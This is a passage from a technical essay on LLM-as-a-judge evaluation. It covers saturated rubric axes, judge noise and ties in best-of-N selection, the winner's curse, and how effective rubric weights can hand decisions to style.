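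The teachers' written comments show clearer differences. They praised the discussion method for creative ideas and ready-made worksheets, and complained that handouts from the single prompt needed a lot of editing. The rubric had no axis for creativity or for how much work an activity saves teachers, so the scores could hardly reflect these differences.

### Axes and tasks without a ceiling

In other studies, judges give high marks on one axis and lower marks on several others. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) had five judges mark the conversations of 17 customer-support models from 1 to 5 on five axes. The table gives the judges' average marks for the strongest model, a mid-range model and the weakest.

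| Axis | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail compliance | 4.68 | 4.10 | 3.44 |
| Communication quality | 4.23 | 2.86 | 1.56 |
| Resolution efficiency | 3.75 | 2.49 | 1.38 |
| Tool-use correctness | 3.65 | 3.09 | 2.25 |
| Workflow adherence | 3.51 | 2.66 | 1.38 |

GPT-5.4's average of 4.68 for guardrail compliance means that at least 68 per cent of its marks were 5s, because judges give whole marks and every other mark is 4 or lower. The axis is therefore close to saturation for GPT-5.4. It still separates GPT-5.4 from much weaker models, and the same judges' average scores on the other axes were well below 5.

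LLM judges often compress essay scores toward the middle of the scale. *MAGIC* (2025) plots the marks for each trait of essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Gemma 3 12B's marks stayed close to the middle, while human raters used the full range. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) investigates the same tendency in clinical scoring, where a judge that avoids extreme marks can distort screening decisions.

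Severity can also differ between axes. On the English learners' essays described earlier, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev Score marked cohesion 0.59 levels too low on average and grammar 1.60 levels too low. Learners' essays contain many visible mistakes, whereas modern language models usually write fluently, which may partly explain why high marks are more common in chat evaluations.

### Four possible causes

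A judge may give a text top marks because the text meets the criterion, because the top anchor is too easy to meet, because the judge sees the text without others to compare it with, or because the judge is too weak to find the remaining faults. Researchers have isolated the effect of the texts in a controlled comparison. They have also shown that weak judges miss faults, but not that this explains the many top marks. The effects of the anchor and of judging texts alone remain conjecture.

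### Texts that deserve their marks

If high marks are correct, the same judge should give lower marks to worse texts, and independent experts should confirm the high ones. The judge met the first condition in Mehrabi and colleagues' comparison of gold references with system outputs, described earlier.

Results from Kim and colleagues also fit this explanation. GPT-5-mini gave its own Arena-Hard answers the average of 97.4 out of 100 mentioned earlier. If it used only whole marks on the scale from 0 to 5, at least 87 per cent of those answers got a 5. Using the same scale, it gave its own answers to AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, an average of only 70.7 out of 100. This comparison is less controlled than Mehrabi's because the task changed along with the answers. A wrong result in competition mathematics is a definite error, while a response to an open-ended request can be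 mediocre without containing a mistake.

The quality of the solutions can't explain the Qwen judges' high marks in mathematics, since more than half of the models' solutions were wrong. Girrbach's data are harder to interpret because a rejected response may still be good, and the comparison relied on GPT-4's preferences instead of human marks on the same scale. Human marks for other model responses suggest that most fall well short of perfect. In FLASK and BiGGen-Bench, two collections used elsewhere in Girrbach and colleagues' paper, human ratings averaged 3.81 and 3.49 out of 5, with standard deviations above 1.

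### Anchors that ask too little

To test whether an undemanding top anchor causes the high marks, an evaluator would rewrite only that anchor, have the same judge rescore the same texts, and check whether the weaker texts lose their top marks first. None of the studies above ran this experiment on a saturated axis.

Their prompts do show that strict wording isn't enough to prevent high marks. In Girrbach's prompt, a 5 requires a flawless response that is as helpful, thorough and precise as possible, and a response that lacks some depth should get a 4. Son's description of a 10 is similarly strict. Judges that followed these descriptions literally would have given far fewer high marks.

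Son and colleagues also tried two other prompts, one that graded proofs from 0 to 7 and one that asked only whether the solution was correct. The rankings hardly changed, with correlations above 0.9 between prompts. But they ran this check only on the GPT-OSS judges, which had no pile-up of top marks, so it can't show whether a different prompt would reduce one.

An undemanding anchor is a more plausible explanation for the lesson activities. To get the top mark on alignment, an activity only has to clearly match and directly support the objectives. Every generator received the objectives in its prompt, so a competent one should manage that. Wang and colleagues conclude that standard rubrics may not capture what experienced teachers value. A stricter alignment anchor would solve only part of that problem, because it still wouldn't reward creativity or ready-made worksheets.

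*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) offers indirect evidence on whether a rubric's wording affects verdicts. A probe given only the rubric's text, not the response, predicted judges' verdicts better than chance on two sets of rubrics. Some criteria therefore tend to get the same verdict across many responses. Their wording may make them easy to pass, or most responses may really satisfy them. The paper doesn't claim a causal effect.

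### Responses judged alone

Girrbach and colleagues attribute the generous ratings to the lack of a reference, because "most responses seem strong in isolation". This is plausible, since a response about the phases of the Moon can look complete until the judge sees another that includes a step it left out.

A direct test would take pairs of responses that the judge tied when rating each one alone, and show it both together. If rating them alone had hidden a real difference, the judge should now pick the better response much more than half the time. Just naming a winner wouldn't be enough, because a judge that has to choose will pick one even when the responses are equally good. Girrbach and colleagues mention that pairwise prompts can help, but they didn't run this test on their tied pairs.

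Judges that score one text at a time don't always give high marks. The GPT-OSS judges also saw one solution at a time, yet they used the whole scale. The judges in Sunkavalli's essay audit scored essays individually and were mostly severe. If the lack of a comparison does contribute to generous marks, its effect must depend on the judge and the kind of text.

### Faults that the judge misses

A judge can't deduct marks for a fault it doesn't detect. To test whether missed faults cause a ceiling, an evaluator needs texts with faults that experts have identified or planted, along with texts that have no known faults. If missed faults are the cause, a stronger judge with the same prompt should give the faulty texts lower marks and still score the others near the top.

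Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, compared a weaker and a stronger judge in this way, though with verdicts of correct or incorrect instead of graded marks. They revised Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems, and kept 4,181 that have an exact answer. Omni-Judge, a model trained for this benchmark, and GPT-5 mini then checked five language models' answers against the reference answers.

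The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases. After they excluded cases with errors in the problem or reference answer, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4 per cent of the rest, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equivalent. In one case it rejected a correct answer that differed from the reference only in how far a fraction had been simplified.

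These errors hid a real difference between models. When GPT-5 mini was the judge, Gemini 3 Pro got 89.9 per cent of the problems right and GPT-5 got 84.5 per cent. When Omni-Judge was the judge, both got about 83.5 per cent, within a tenth of a percentage point of each other. For all five models, the gap between the judges was largest on the hardest quarter of the problems.

But Omni-Judge gave four of the five models a lower score than GPT-5 mini did. The figures for GPT-5 imply that Omni-Judge made errors in both directions. It rejected roughly 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted roughly 150 of the 650 or so that GPT-5 mini rejected. A weak judge produces a ceiling only if its errors mostly favour the text it grades, and more of Omni-Judge's errors went the other way.

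Judge errors can also create a ceiling below the maximum score. Omni-MATH included 61 problems that originally came with an image, which was often missing from the dataset. For 28 of them, GPT-5 replied that there wasn't enough information. As judges, GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies incorrect and Omni-Judge marked 27 incorrect. With this grading, even a better model can't earn these points by correctly identifying a problem as unsolvable.

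The mathematics judges in Son's study also missed faults. The gap between their average marks for correct and incorrect solutions narrowed as the problems became harder for the judges to solve. Of 112 incorrect solutions that GPT-OSS-120B had scored above its average for the problem, 71 per cent skipped steps needed to check the argument and 69 per cent contained incorrect reasoning. Son and colleagues had selected solutions that their own alternative method scored low, so these percentages may not hold for all missed faults.

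However, the judges that miss faults are not always the ones that give the most top marks. GPT-OSS-120B missed the faults in those 112 solutions but spread its marks across the scale. Qwen3-235B's marks were the most concentrated near 10, yet it separated correct from incorrect solutions slightly better than the smaller Qwen3 model.

Some correlational evidence suggests that weaker judges are more generous. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve models answered questions and graded one another, and those whose own answers scored higher tended to give lower marks (a correlation of −0.685). Part of this correlation may come from the design. If each model grades all the others but not itself, the best model never grades the best answers, so the average mark it gives will be slightly lower even if all twelve are equally strict. *Agents-as-Peers* also cautions that stricter judges aren't necessarily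 more accurate.

In the customer-support study by Laskar and colleagues, the two open-weight judges passed more conversations than the three proprietary judges for all 17 models. GPT-5.4's pass rate was 34 per cent with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 59 per cent with Gemma-4-31B. This shows that some judges are more lenient than others, but not that the higher pass rates are wrong.

*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compares judges with human experts on a rubric made up mostly of faults, so a response's score rises when a judge leaves a fault unmarked. Four of the five judges gave higher average scores than the experts, which means they marked too few faults overall. They may have missed the faults or considered them too minor to count. The experts' average score was only 36 per cent, so this is evidence of leniency far below any ceiling.

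### The influence of the numbers themselves

A fifth possibility is that judges respond to the numbers on the scale as well as to the descriptions. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested this by reversing the numbering of the rubric levels, so that the best description had the lowest number, and then converting the marks back to the original scale. A judge guided only by the descriptions would give the same verdicts under both numberings, apart from the usual variation between runs. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the converted marks never agreed with the original marks more than two ordinary runs agreed with each other, and in most cases they agreed less.

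An effect of this kind could help explain why Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-20B used the scale so differently even though they separated correct from incorrect solutions about equally well, but this result doesn't establish that judges favour high numbers. Reversing the scale for the Qwen judges would help test this. If their marks still clustered at the best description, now numbered 1, the judges would be lenient about the mathematics. If the marks stayed near 10, which would now describe a completely incorrect solution, the number would be the cause.

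## What noise does to selection when scores are close or tied

When the leading scores in best-of-N selection are close, noise can put a weaker text first, and when they are equal, the choice has to depend on something other than the judge. We can use the earlier model of a single mark to work out how much quality is lost as a result.

### The expected gain on one axis

Suppose a language model writes $N$ responses to a prompt and a judge scores each once on one axis, for now without rounding or an upper limit. Quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_q$. The judge's noise is independent of quality and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. As before, $b$ is the rise in score for each extra mark of quality. The correlation between score and quality is then

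$$\rho = \frac{b\,\sigma_q}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}.$$

The highest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution has an expected value, $E[\max_N]$, of 1.03 for four draws, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen. The winning score therefore lies, on average, that many standard deviations above the mean score. A text whose score is one standard deviation above the mean has an expected quality only $\rho$ standard deviations above the mean. Compared with a random pick, the expected gain in quality, in standard deviations of quality, is

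$$G = \rho \, E[\max{}_N].$$

With eight responses, $\sigma_q = 1$ and $\sigma_e = 0.5$, a judge with no compression ($b = 1$) has a $\rho$ of 0.89 and a gain of 1.27, not far below the 1.42 of a perfect judge. At $b = 0.2$, $\rho$ falls to 0.37 and the gain to 0.53. Without noise, $\rho$ would be 1 at either slope, so here too compression reduces the gain only when the scores are noisy.

If errors are independent across ratings, averaging 16 ratings cuts the noise to a quarter and restores the gain at $b = 0.2$ to 1.21. Real errors are only partly independent, and averaging doesn't reduce the errors that persist across runs. If $\sigma_e^2$ splits between lasting and run-to-run errors in the same 14-to-8 ratio as in Sunkavalli's essay audit, 16 ratings raise the gain only from 0.53 to 0.63.

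### The formula against real judges

A perfect judge gains $E[\max_N]$ and a random choice gains nothing, so $\rho$ is also the share of the possible gain that a judge achieves. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured both quantities for five judges. Each judge scored four responses to each of about 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Reference scores supplied with the data stood in for true quality.

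| Judge | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The two columns nearly match, even though real scores are neither continuous nor exactly normal. A small pilot that used four responses from a single model, the usual arrangement in best-of-N, doesn't fit this pattern. Its correlation was 0.29, but the judge achieved only 2.2 per cent of the possible gain. The pilot had 24 prompts, so this could be chance.

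The correlation must be measured among responses to the same prompt. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5 scored responses to 5,000 prompts, and its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores over the whole dataset. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27, and GPT-5 achieved 21 per cent of the possible gain. The overall correlation was higher because GPT-5's scores and the reference scores were both generally lower for some prompts than for others, which doesn't help anyone choose between responses to one prompt.

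### When the noise isn't normal

Even the right correlation may not predict the gain when $N$ is large. According to *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026), two sets of scores can have similar correlations with human ratings but produce different gains. A correlation summarises all the texts, whereas selection depends mainly on the few with the highest scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues point out in *Whether or Where?* (2026) that at $N = 64$, half of all winners come from the top 1 per cent of scores.

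They also analyzed other kinds of error when true quality has fixed limits. With normal errors, a larger $N$ keeps improving the choice. With Laplace errors, which are more often large, the gain levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, the gain eventually falls back to zero, because an extreme score is more likely to come from an extreme error than from high quality. If the errors are largest for the worst texts, even normal noise can make best-of-N worse than a random pick. In their tests on real candidates with trained reward models, such declines were rare and occurred only in code generation.

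Other evidence favours the normal model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained small reward models on preferences from a much larger one, then used the small models to select responses. A formula that treats selection as noisy comparisons among independent normal draws fitted the gains with an R² of 97 to 99 per cent. However, the study also used the larger model to measure quality, so the fit doesn't show that human judgments behave the same way.

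Whole-number marks also limit the gain from selection. With enough candidates, at least one will get the top mark, and the expected quality of the selected text levels off at the average for texts with that mark.

### A hard ceiling

Suppose the judge makes no errors but gives the top mark to the best 60 per cent of texts. Among eight candidates, an average of 4.8 will then tie for first place. The probability that at least two do so is

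$$1 - 0.4^8 - 8 \times 0.6 \times 0.4^7 = 0.991.$$

A random pick among the tied texts has the average quality of the best 60 per cent, which is 0.64 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect judge with no ceiling would gain 1.42 standard deviations over the mean. With sixteen candidates, the perfect judge's gain rises to 1.77, but the gain under the ceiling stays at 0.64.

Expected rank also measures the loss. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) shows that without ties the winner's expected rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, is $N/(N+1)$, and that ties can only lower it. The formula gives 0.89 for eight candidates, while a random pick from the best 60 per cent has an expected rank of 0.70.

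The ceiling harms selection here about as much as compression did at $b = 0.2$. But averaging doesn't help if every rating is the top mark, since the mean of sixteen 5s is still 5. It can help only if some texts occasionally get a lower mark, as with the mathematics solutions that Son and colleagues had rated 64 times.

Ties can be common well below the maximum score, as they were with Landesberg's GPT-5 judge. It could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 66.5 per cent of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. Each prompt had four responses, which form six pairs. At most three of those pairs can tie unless all four scores are equal, so GPT-5 must have given all four responses the same score on at least 33 per cent of the prompts.

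The top score was tied on 99 per cent of a sample of 500 prompts. Averaging five ratings of each response reduced this to 29 per cent, but the judge's accuracy in choosing the best response rose only from 48.4 to 51.4 per cent. Most of the new winners were evidently little better than random picks. Landesberg also simulated rescoring only the top two responses when their scores were close, which reached 51.0 per cent with an average of 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

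### How software breaks ties

Programs often find the highest score with argmax, a function that returns the position of the maximum in a list. In NumPy, a Python library for numerical arrays, argmax returns the first position when several values tie for the maximum. According to the documentation for MindSpore, a machine learning framework, the result may not be the first on Ascend processors. In a forum thread about the PyTorch library, *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a user of version 1.6 reported getting the last of four equal values, and someone replied that they recalled version 1.7 fixing this. When scores are tied, a change of hardware or software version can change which text is chosen.

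If the candidates are independent samples from the same model, their order is unrelated to their quality, so taking the first of those tied for the top mark is repeatable and, on average, as good as picking one of them at random. But most of the candidates then didn't need to be generated. In the ceiling example, the first of the eight wins 60 per cent of the time, and one of the first three wins 94 per cent of the time. A program that stopped generating at the first top mark would return the same text after an average of 1.7 responses.

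Breaking ties by choosing the first response listed introduces a bias when the order is related to some property of the responses. If the program lists one model's responses before another's, the first model wins every tie between them. If it adds responses to the list as they finish, shorter ones tend to come first.

Random tie-breaking, which both Landesberg and Gui et al. use, avoids this bias. But the chosen text can then differ between runs unless the developer fixes the random seed, and the extra variation makes comparisons between systems less precise.

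A third option is to break ties with a secondary score, such as the total on other axes or the length of the response. That score then decides every tie, even if the developer meant it to carry little weight, which is one way style can determine the outcome. Landesberg tried adding response length when recalibrating the scores of five judges. On average, the share of the possible gain rose by 2.6 percentage points, but agreement with the reference on which of two responses was better fell by 3.7 points. Landesberg attributes the fall to length breaking ties without regard to quality. Part of it may have a simpler cause. This measure of agreement leaves out ties, so pairs the judge had scored as equal were counted only after length separated them.

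### Reading an 8 against a 9

Repeating a judgement many times shows how much noise a single one contains. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, did this with two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and two responses to each of 29 questions on subjects from coding to ethics. At a temperature of 1.0, each judge scored every response 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10 and compared each pair 50 times. On average, 13.6 per cent of comparison verdicts differed from the judge's most frequent verdict on the same pair.

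Differences between questions accounted for 55.3 per cent of the variance in the scores. The other 44.7 per cent was within questions, and Yagubyan attributes it to the judge's randomness. The standard deviation within questions was about 0.60 marks, so the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.2 marks for a single score and about 1.7 for the difference between two single scores. Suppose a judge gives each of two equally good responses an 8 in 18 per cent of ratings, a 9 in 64 per cent and a 10 in 18 per cent. The standard deviation is again 0.60, and the two responses would get different marks 53 per cent of the time.

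Yagubyan concludes that the difference between an 8 and a 9 is not reliable evidence of a difference in quality. It is still weak evidence. The average gap between the two responses' mean scores was 0.19 marks for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If the true gaps and the noise are normally distributed, a response that scores 9 against an 8 would also have the higher mean score in about 63 to 71 per cent of cases. However, the mean score is only the judge's average opinion, which may be wrong.

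The 44.7 per cent figure depends on the responses as well as the judges. Yagubyan deliberately chose strong, closely matched responses, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that reliability statistics can describe the set of responses while appearing to describe the judge. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 2 marks and the noise stayed the same, only about 8 per cent of the variance would be noise.

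The amount of noise also depends on the judge and the task. Yagubyan found an intraclass correlation, a standard measure of reliability, of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, two models from the same company. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, GPT-OSS-120B gave 86 to 90 per cent of answers the same score in all five runs at a temperature of 0.7. Marking a factual list leaves less room for judgment than rating an essay or a piece of advice.

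Lowering the temperature makes scores more repeatable. When Sunkavalli repeated part of the essay audit at a temperature of 0, the run-to-run variance fell by 38 to 100 per cent, depending on the judge. But at this temperature a judge gives its most likely mark, so identical marks are not evidence that it was certain.

### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a judge gives each of eight explanations a 5 for clarity in 30 per cent of ratings and a 4 in the rest, so each averages 4.3. If the judge rates each explanation once and the highest score wins, the winner will have a 5 in 94 per cent of cases. Its expected score on a second rating would still be 4.3.

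Choosing the highest score favours texts with lucky errors. Statisticians call the resulting overstatement the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size under normal noise. In the notation used here, the error in the winning score averages

$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}} \, E[\max{}_N].$$

In the earlier example with $b = 1$, the winner's score is on average 1.59 marks above the mean score, and 0.32 of those marks are noise. With $b = 0.2$, the gap is 0.77 marks, of which 0.66 are noise.

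Hu and Tang studied the effect in programs that repeatedly rewrite an instruction for a language model and keep the version that answers the most questions correctly. When the program chose between versions using 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on them than on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. No LLM judge was involved, but selection inflates the best score in the same way.

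The remedy is to score the winner again and leave out the ratings used to select it. Hu and Tang found that scoring on 64 questions never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported improvement, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. New ratings from the same LLM judge correct only for luck in the first run, so detecting consistent overrating requires a different judge or a human.

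A judge can pick the best text and still give it an inflated score. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, separates the error in the winner's estimated value from the loss caused by choosing an inferior option. That loss depends only on which option wins.

The selection margin, the gap in score between the chosen text and the runner-up, is also hard to interpret without comparing it with the spread of repeated ratings. Among eight normal draws, the highest is on average 0.57 standard deviations above the second highest. With $b = 0.2$ and $\sigma_e = 0.5$, the average margin is 0.31 marks. Doubling the noise widens it to 0.58 marks but cuts the expected gain from 0.53 to 0.28, so the choice looks clearer even though it is worse on average.

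In Landesberg's data, the margin was almost uncorrelated (−0.03) with how much better the best response was than the chosen one. On the sample of 500 prompts, the spread of five repeated scores correlated more strongly with that difference (0.26).

### When ties cost nothing

Ties are harmless if the tied texts are equally good. Otherwise, choosing among them at random loses, on average, the difference between the best text's quality and their average quality. Landesberg gives an example in which four tied responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, so a random choice loses about 0.16. If all four had a quality of 0.70, it would lose nothing. The loss is also small when all the candidates are similar in quality, because the gains above are measured in standard deviations of quality.

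On some tasks, candidates with tied scores are nearly equal in quality. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) selects answers to causal reasoning problems with a score that has only seven values, so the top candidates often tie, and the program normally takes the first. In seven of eight tests, always taking the worst tied candidate instead lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the tied answers must nearly always have been all correct or all incorrect. In the remaining test, the choice of tie rule changed accuracy by up to 4.3 points.

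Open-ended responses are different, because many of the judge's ties hid differences that it could detect when it compared the responses directly. In Landesberg's main dataset, the judge gave equal scores to 66.5 per cent of pairs, while only 16.1 per cent had equal reference scores. The reference scores may be separating some responses that people would consider equal. But Landesberg also ran the direct test described earlier, showing GPT-5 both responses at once. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 had tied the responses when scoring each alone, but the reference favoured one. GPT-5 now chose a winner in 97.9 per cent of these pairs and agreed with the reference in 78.5 per cent. Agreement was 66.3 per cent where the reference scores were close and 94.1 per cent where they were far apart.

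A blind human comparison would test whether tied responses are equal on the axis without relying on the judge. An evaluator would collect pairs of responses that tied for first place in best-of-N runs and show each pair to at least two people, in random order and without the scores. The raters should judge only the quality that the axis is meant to measure, since an overall preference could reflect other qualities. They should also be able to answer that they see no difference.

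A single rater's choice of a winner proves little, as with an LLM judge, so the useful measure is how often independent raters pick the same one. If the texts are equally good, two raters who each express a preference should agree about half the time. If each rater picks the better text 72 per cent of the time, they will agree on 60 per cent of pairs. With 200 pairs, that result would be nearly three standard errors above chance.

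Raters could still agree more often than chance because they share a preference for longer or better formatted responses. The evaluator can check this by repeating the analysis on pairs of similar length and format. If the raters still agree more often than chance, random tie-breaking is discarding real differences in quality. If agreement is close to 50% and the sample is large enough to detect a difference that matters, the developer can choose either text without paying for more ratings.

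## How a saturated axis hands the decision to style

When several axes add up to a total, and texts tie on one axis, their scores on the other axes determine their order. Psychometricians, who study tests and measurement, distinguish between an axis's nominal and effective weights. The nominal weight is the number that the developer puts into the formula for the total. The effective weight shows how much the axis really counts, measured as the share of the variance in total scores that it contributes.

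### Nominal and effective weight

Let $s_k$ be the mark on axis $k$, $w_k$ its nominal weight and $S$ the weighted total, with the weights adding up to 1. The effective weight of the axis is

$$e_k = \frac{w_k \, \mathrm{Cov}(s_k, S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}.$$

The covariance measures how much the mark and the total vary together. Because $S$ is the sum of the terms $w_k s_k$, its variance is the sum of the terms $w_k \, \mathrm{Cov}(s_k, S)$, so the effective weights also add up to 1. If every text gets the same mark on an axis, that mark's covariance with the total is zero, and so is the axis's effective weight, whatever its nominal weight.

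Here are six invented answers to one question, with the nominal weights in brackets.

| Answer | Accuracy (0.5) | Depth (0.3) | Style (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4.1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.8 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| F | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.6 |
| **Effective weight** | **0%** | **31%** | **69%** | |

The developer wanted accuracy to count for half of the total and style for a fifth. In this set, style contributes more than two-thirds of the variance in the total, and accuracy contributes none. D and E tie with top marks on every axis, so choosing between them requires a tie-breaking rule.

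Even the 31 per cent for depth overstates how much depth affects which answer wins, because it comes entirely from answer A, which had no chance of winning. Without A, every depth score would be 5 and the effective weight of style would be 100 per cent. Developers who use best-of-N should therefore calculate effective weights using only the top candidates, because a few weak answers can make a rubric look more balanced than it is among the answers that could win.

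Even with an effective weight of zero, the saturated accuracy axis can still screen out answers with errors that the judge can detect, but it can't help choose among the answers that pass. If a seventh answer scores 3 for accuracy and 5 for both depth and style, its total is 4.0, the lowest of all. Adding this answer raises the effective weight of accuracy from 0 to 60 per cent, but the order of the other six stays the same.

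Brennan (2016), in *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, applies the same formula to exams that combine multiple-choice and free-response questions, separately for the variance in candidates' true scores and the variance from measurement error. In his illustration, 100 multiple-choice questions make up 60 per cent of the score range and four free-response questions the other 40 per cent. The free-response part contributes 42 per cent of the true-score variance but 68 per cent of the error variance.

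A nearly saturated axis can have a substantial effective weight even when its scores vary only by chance. Suppose a judge gives 5 for accuracy 90 per cent of the time and 4 otherwise, purely at random. With a weight of 0.5, accuracy adds 0.0225 to the variance of the total. If style has a standard deviation of one mark and a weight of 0.2, it adds 0.04. With no other variation, accuracy accounts for 36 per cent of the variance, which is its effective weight, and all of that is noise. A developer who saw only the 36 per cent figure might conclude that differences in accuracy still had a substantial effect on the ranking.

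The formula also has to divide the variance that axes share. According to *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* (Carlson, 2014), a component's unique contribution to the variance of the total is unambiguously defined only when the components are uncorrelated. In the table, depth alone accounts for 13 per cent of the variance and style alone for 52 per cent. The remaining 35 per cent comes from their covariance, since answer A is lowest on both. The formula gives each axis half of that shared part. Under another rule, depth's share could be anywhere from 13 to 48 per cent, but accuracy's would still be zero.

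### Which axis takes over

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, found six saturated axes in a single rubric. They used 100 human-written short stories from WritingPrompts, a public dataset, and 100 stories by five language models. Human raters and an LLM judge scored every story from 1 to 5 on 11 axes, without being told who or what had written it. The judge gave every AI-written story a 5 for effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, originality, value and creativity. The human averages for the same stories on those axes ranged from 3.08 to 3.63.

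Most of the remaining variation in the AI-written stories' marks was in usefulness, which averaged 4.07. The reported standard errors imply that this axis had about 85 per cent of the total variance across the 11 axes. That would also be its effective weight in an equally weighted average if the axes were uncorrelated. Usefulness is a strange basis for choosing a short story, and the judge's marks for it also look unreliable, because on the human-written stories they had no statistically significant correlation with the human marks.

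When an axis is saturated, the decision depends on whichever axes still vary, each in proportion to its nominal weight and its spread. In the lesson plans described earlier, that axis was teacher feedback, not style. Style decides the result when the judge gives different marks for style and the same marks for substance, as in the invented table.

But style can also affect the marks on axes that aren't labelled as style. In the story experiment, the judge scored the AI-written stories higher than the human-written ones on all 11 axes, by an average of 0.40 marks. The human raters' average gap was 0.14 marks, and it was statistically significant only for authenticity and elaboration. Tutone and colleagues attribute the judge's preference to the style of AI-written text. The stories also differ in content, so this comparison can't fully separate the two, but the human marks make it unlikely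 that the AI-written stories were as much better as the judge rated them.

Two further results suggest that the judge responds to surface features. On the human-written stories, it agreed best with people about elaboration, which depends partly on length and detail, but the rank correlation was only 0.31. For surprise it was 0.01. The judge also tended to give higher marks, even for originality and novelty, to stories with low perplexity, meaning text that the same model finds predictable. AI-written stories are likely to be both more predictable to a language model and higher-scoring, which could explain some of the link between low perplexity and high marks.

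### Whether the axes measure what they name

Effective weights show which axis moves the total, but not whether the marks on that axis measure the quality it is named for. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, examined this on Arena-Hard Auto, the benchmark built on the Arena-Hard prompts. They had four judges compare each model's response with a baseline model's response on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Each judge chose one of five verdicts on each criterion, from much worse to much better, and then gave an overall verdict on the same scale.

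In Feuer and colleagues' first set of models, the rank correlation between most pairs of criteria was above 0.93, averaged over the four judges. They call this factor collapse. The judges score five criteria, but the five scores contain little more information than one would. If so, changing the criteria's weights would hardly change the ranking, and an axis called "correctness" could be measuring much the same thing as one called "style".

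They also tested how well scores on the five criteria predicted the overall verdict. They fitted a weighted sum, then a more flexible formula with squares and products of the scores, and reported the share of variance that the better of the two left unexplained.

| Judge | Variance in overall verdict left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
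| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

For DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, the marks on the five criteria barely predict which response the judge preferred overall. Some unexplained variance is expected, because the prompt told the judges to weight the criteria differently for each task, while the fitted formula uses the same weights for all tasks. But GPT-4o-mini had the same instruction, and only about a quarter of its variance was unexplained. Missing data may also have distorted DeepSeek's figure. In the two settings used for its no-reasoning figures, the scoring program could not read 13 to 17 per cent of its marks and recorded them as "no preference".

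Arena-Hard Auto turns the individual verdicts into a leaderboard with a method like the Elo ratings used in chess. At the leaderboard level, the five criteria explained 99.8 per cent of the variance. Feuer and colleagues argue that the leaderboard hides the uncertainty in the verdicts. This is a fair warning for anyone choosing between two responses to one prompt, but a weaker criticism of a model ranking, where random errors largely cancel out.

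The correlations above 0.93 are weaker evidence than they look. The models in that first set ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to a version of GPT-4. GPT-4's responses are more correct, more complete and better written than OPT-125M's, so even a judge that assessed each criterion independently would produce high correlations across that set. Correlations that high would be more worrying among eight responses from the same model, where the differences are smaller and a response that is better on one criterion needn't be better on the others.

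### Halo effects in judges and people

One possible cause of factor collapse is the halo effect. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a 1920 paper by Thorndike as evidence of the effect in people.

A halo can make style count for more than its effective weight suggests. If each extra mark of real style also raises the judge's marks for accuracy and depth by a quarter of a mark, then with the weights in the table, a text that improves by one mark in style alone gains 0.2 directly, 0.125 through accuracy and 0.075 through depth. The total is 0.4, twice the weight the developer set for style. Once accuracy reaches 5, style can no longer raise the score through accuracy, but by then the halo may have helped bring weaker answers up to the top mark.

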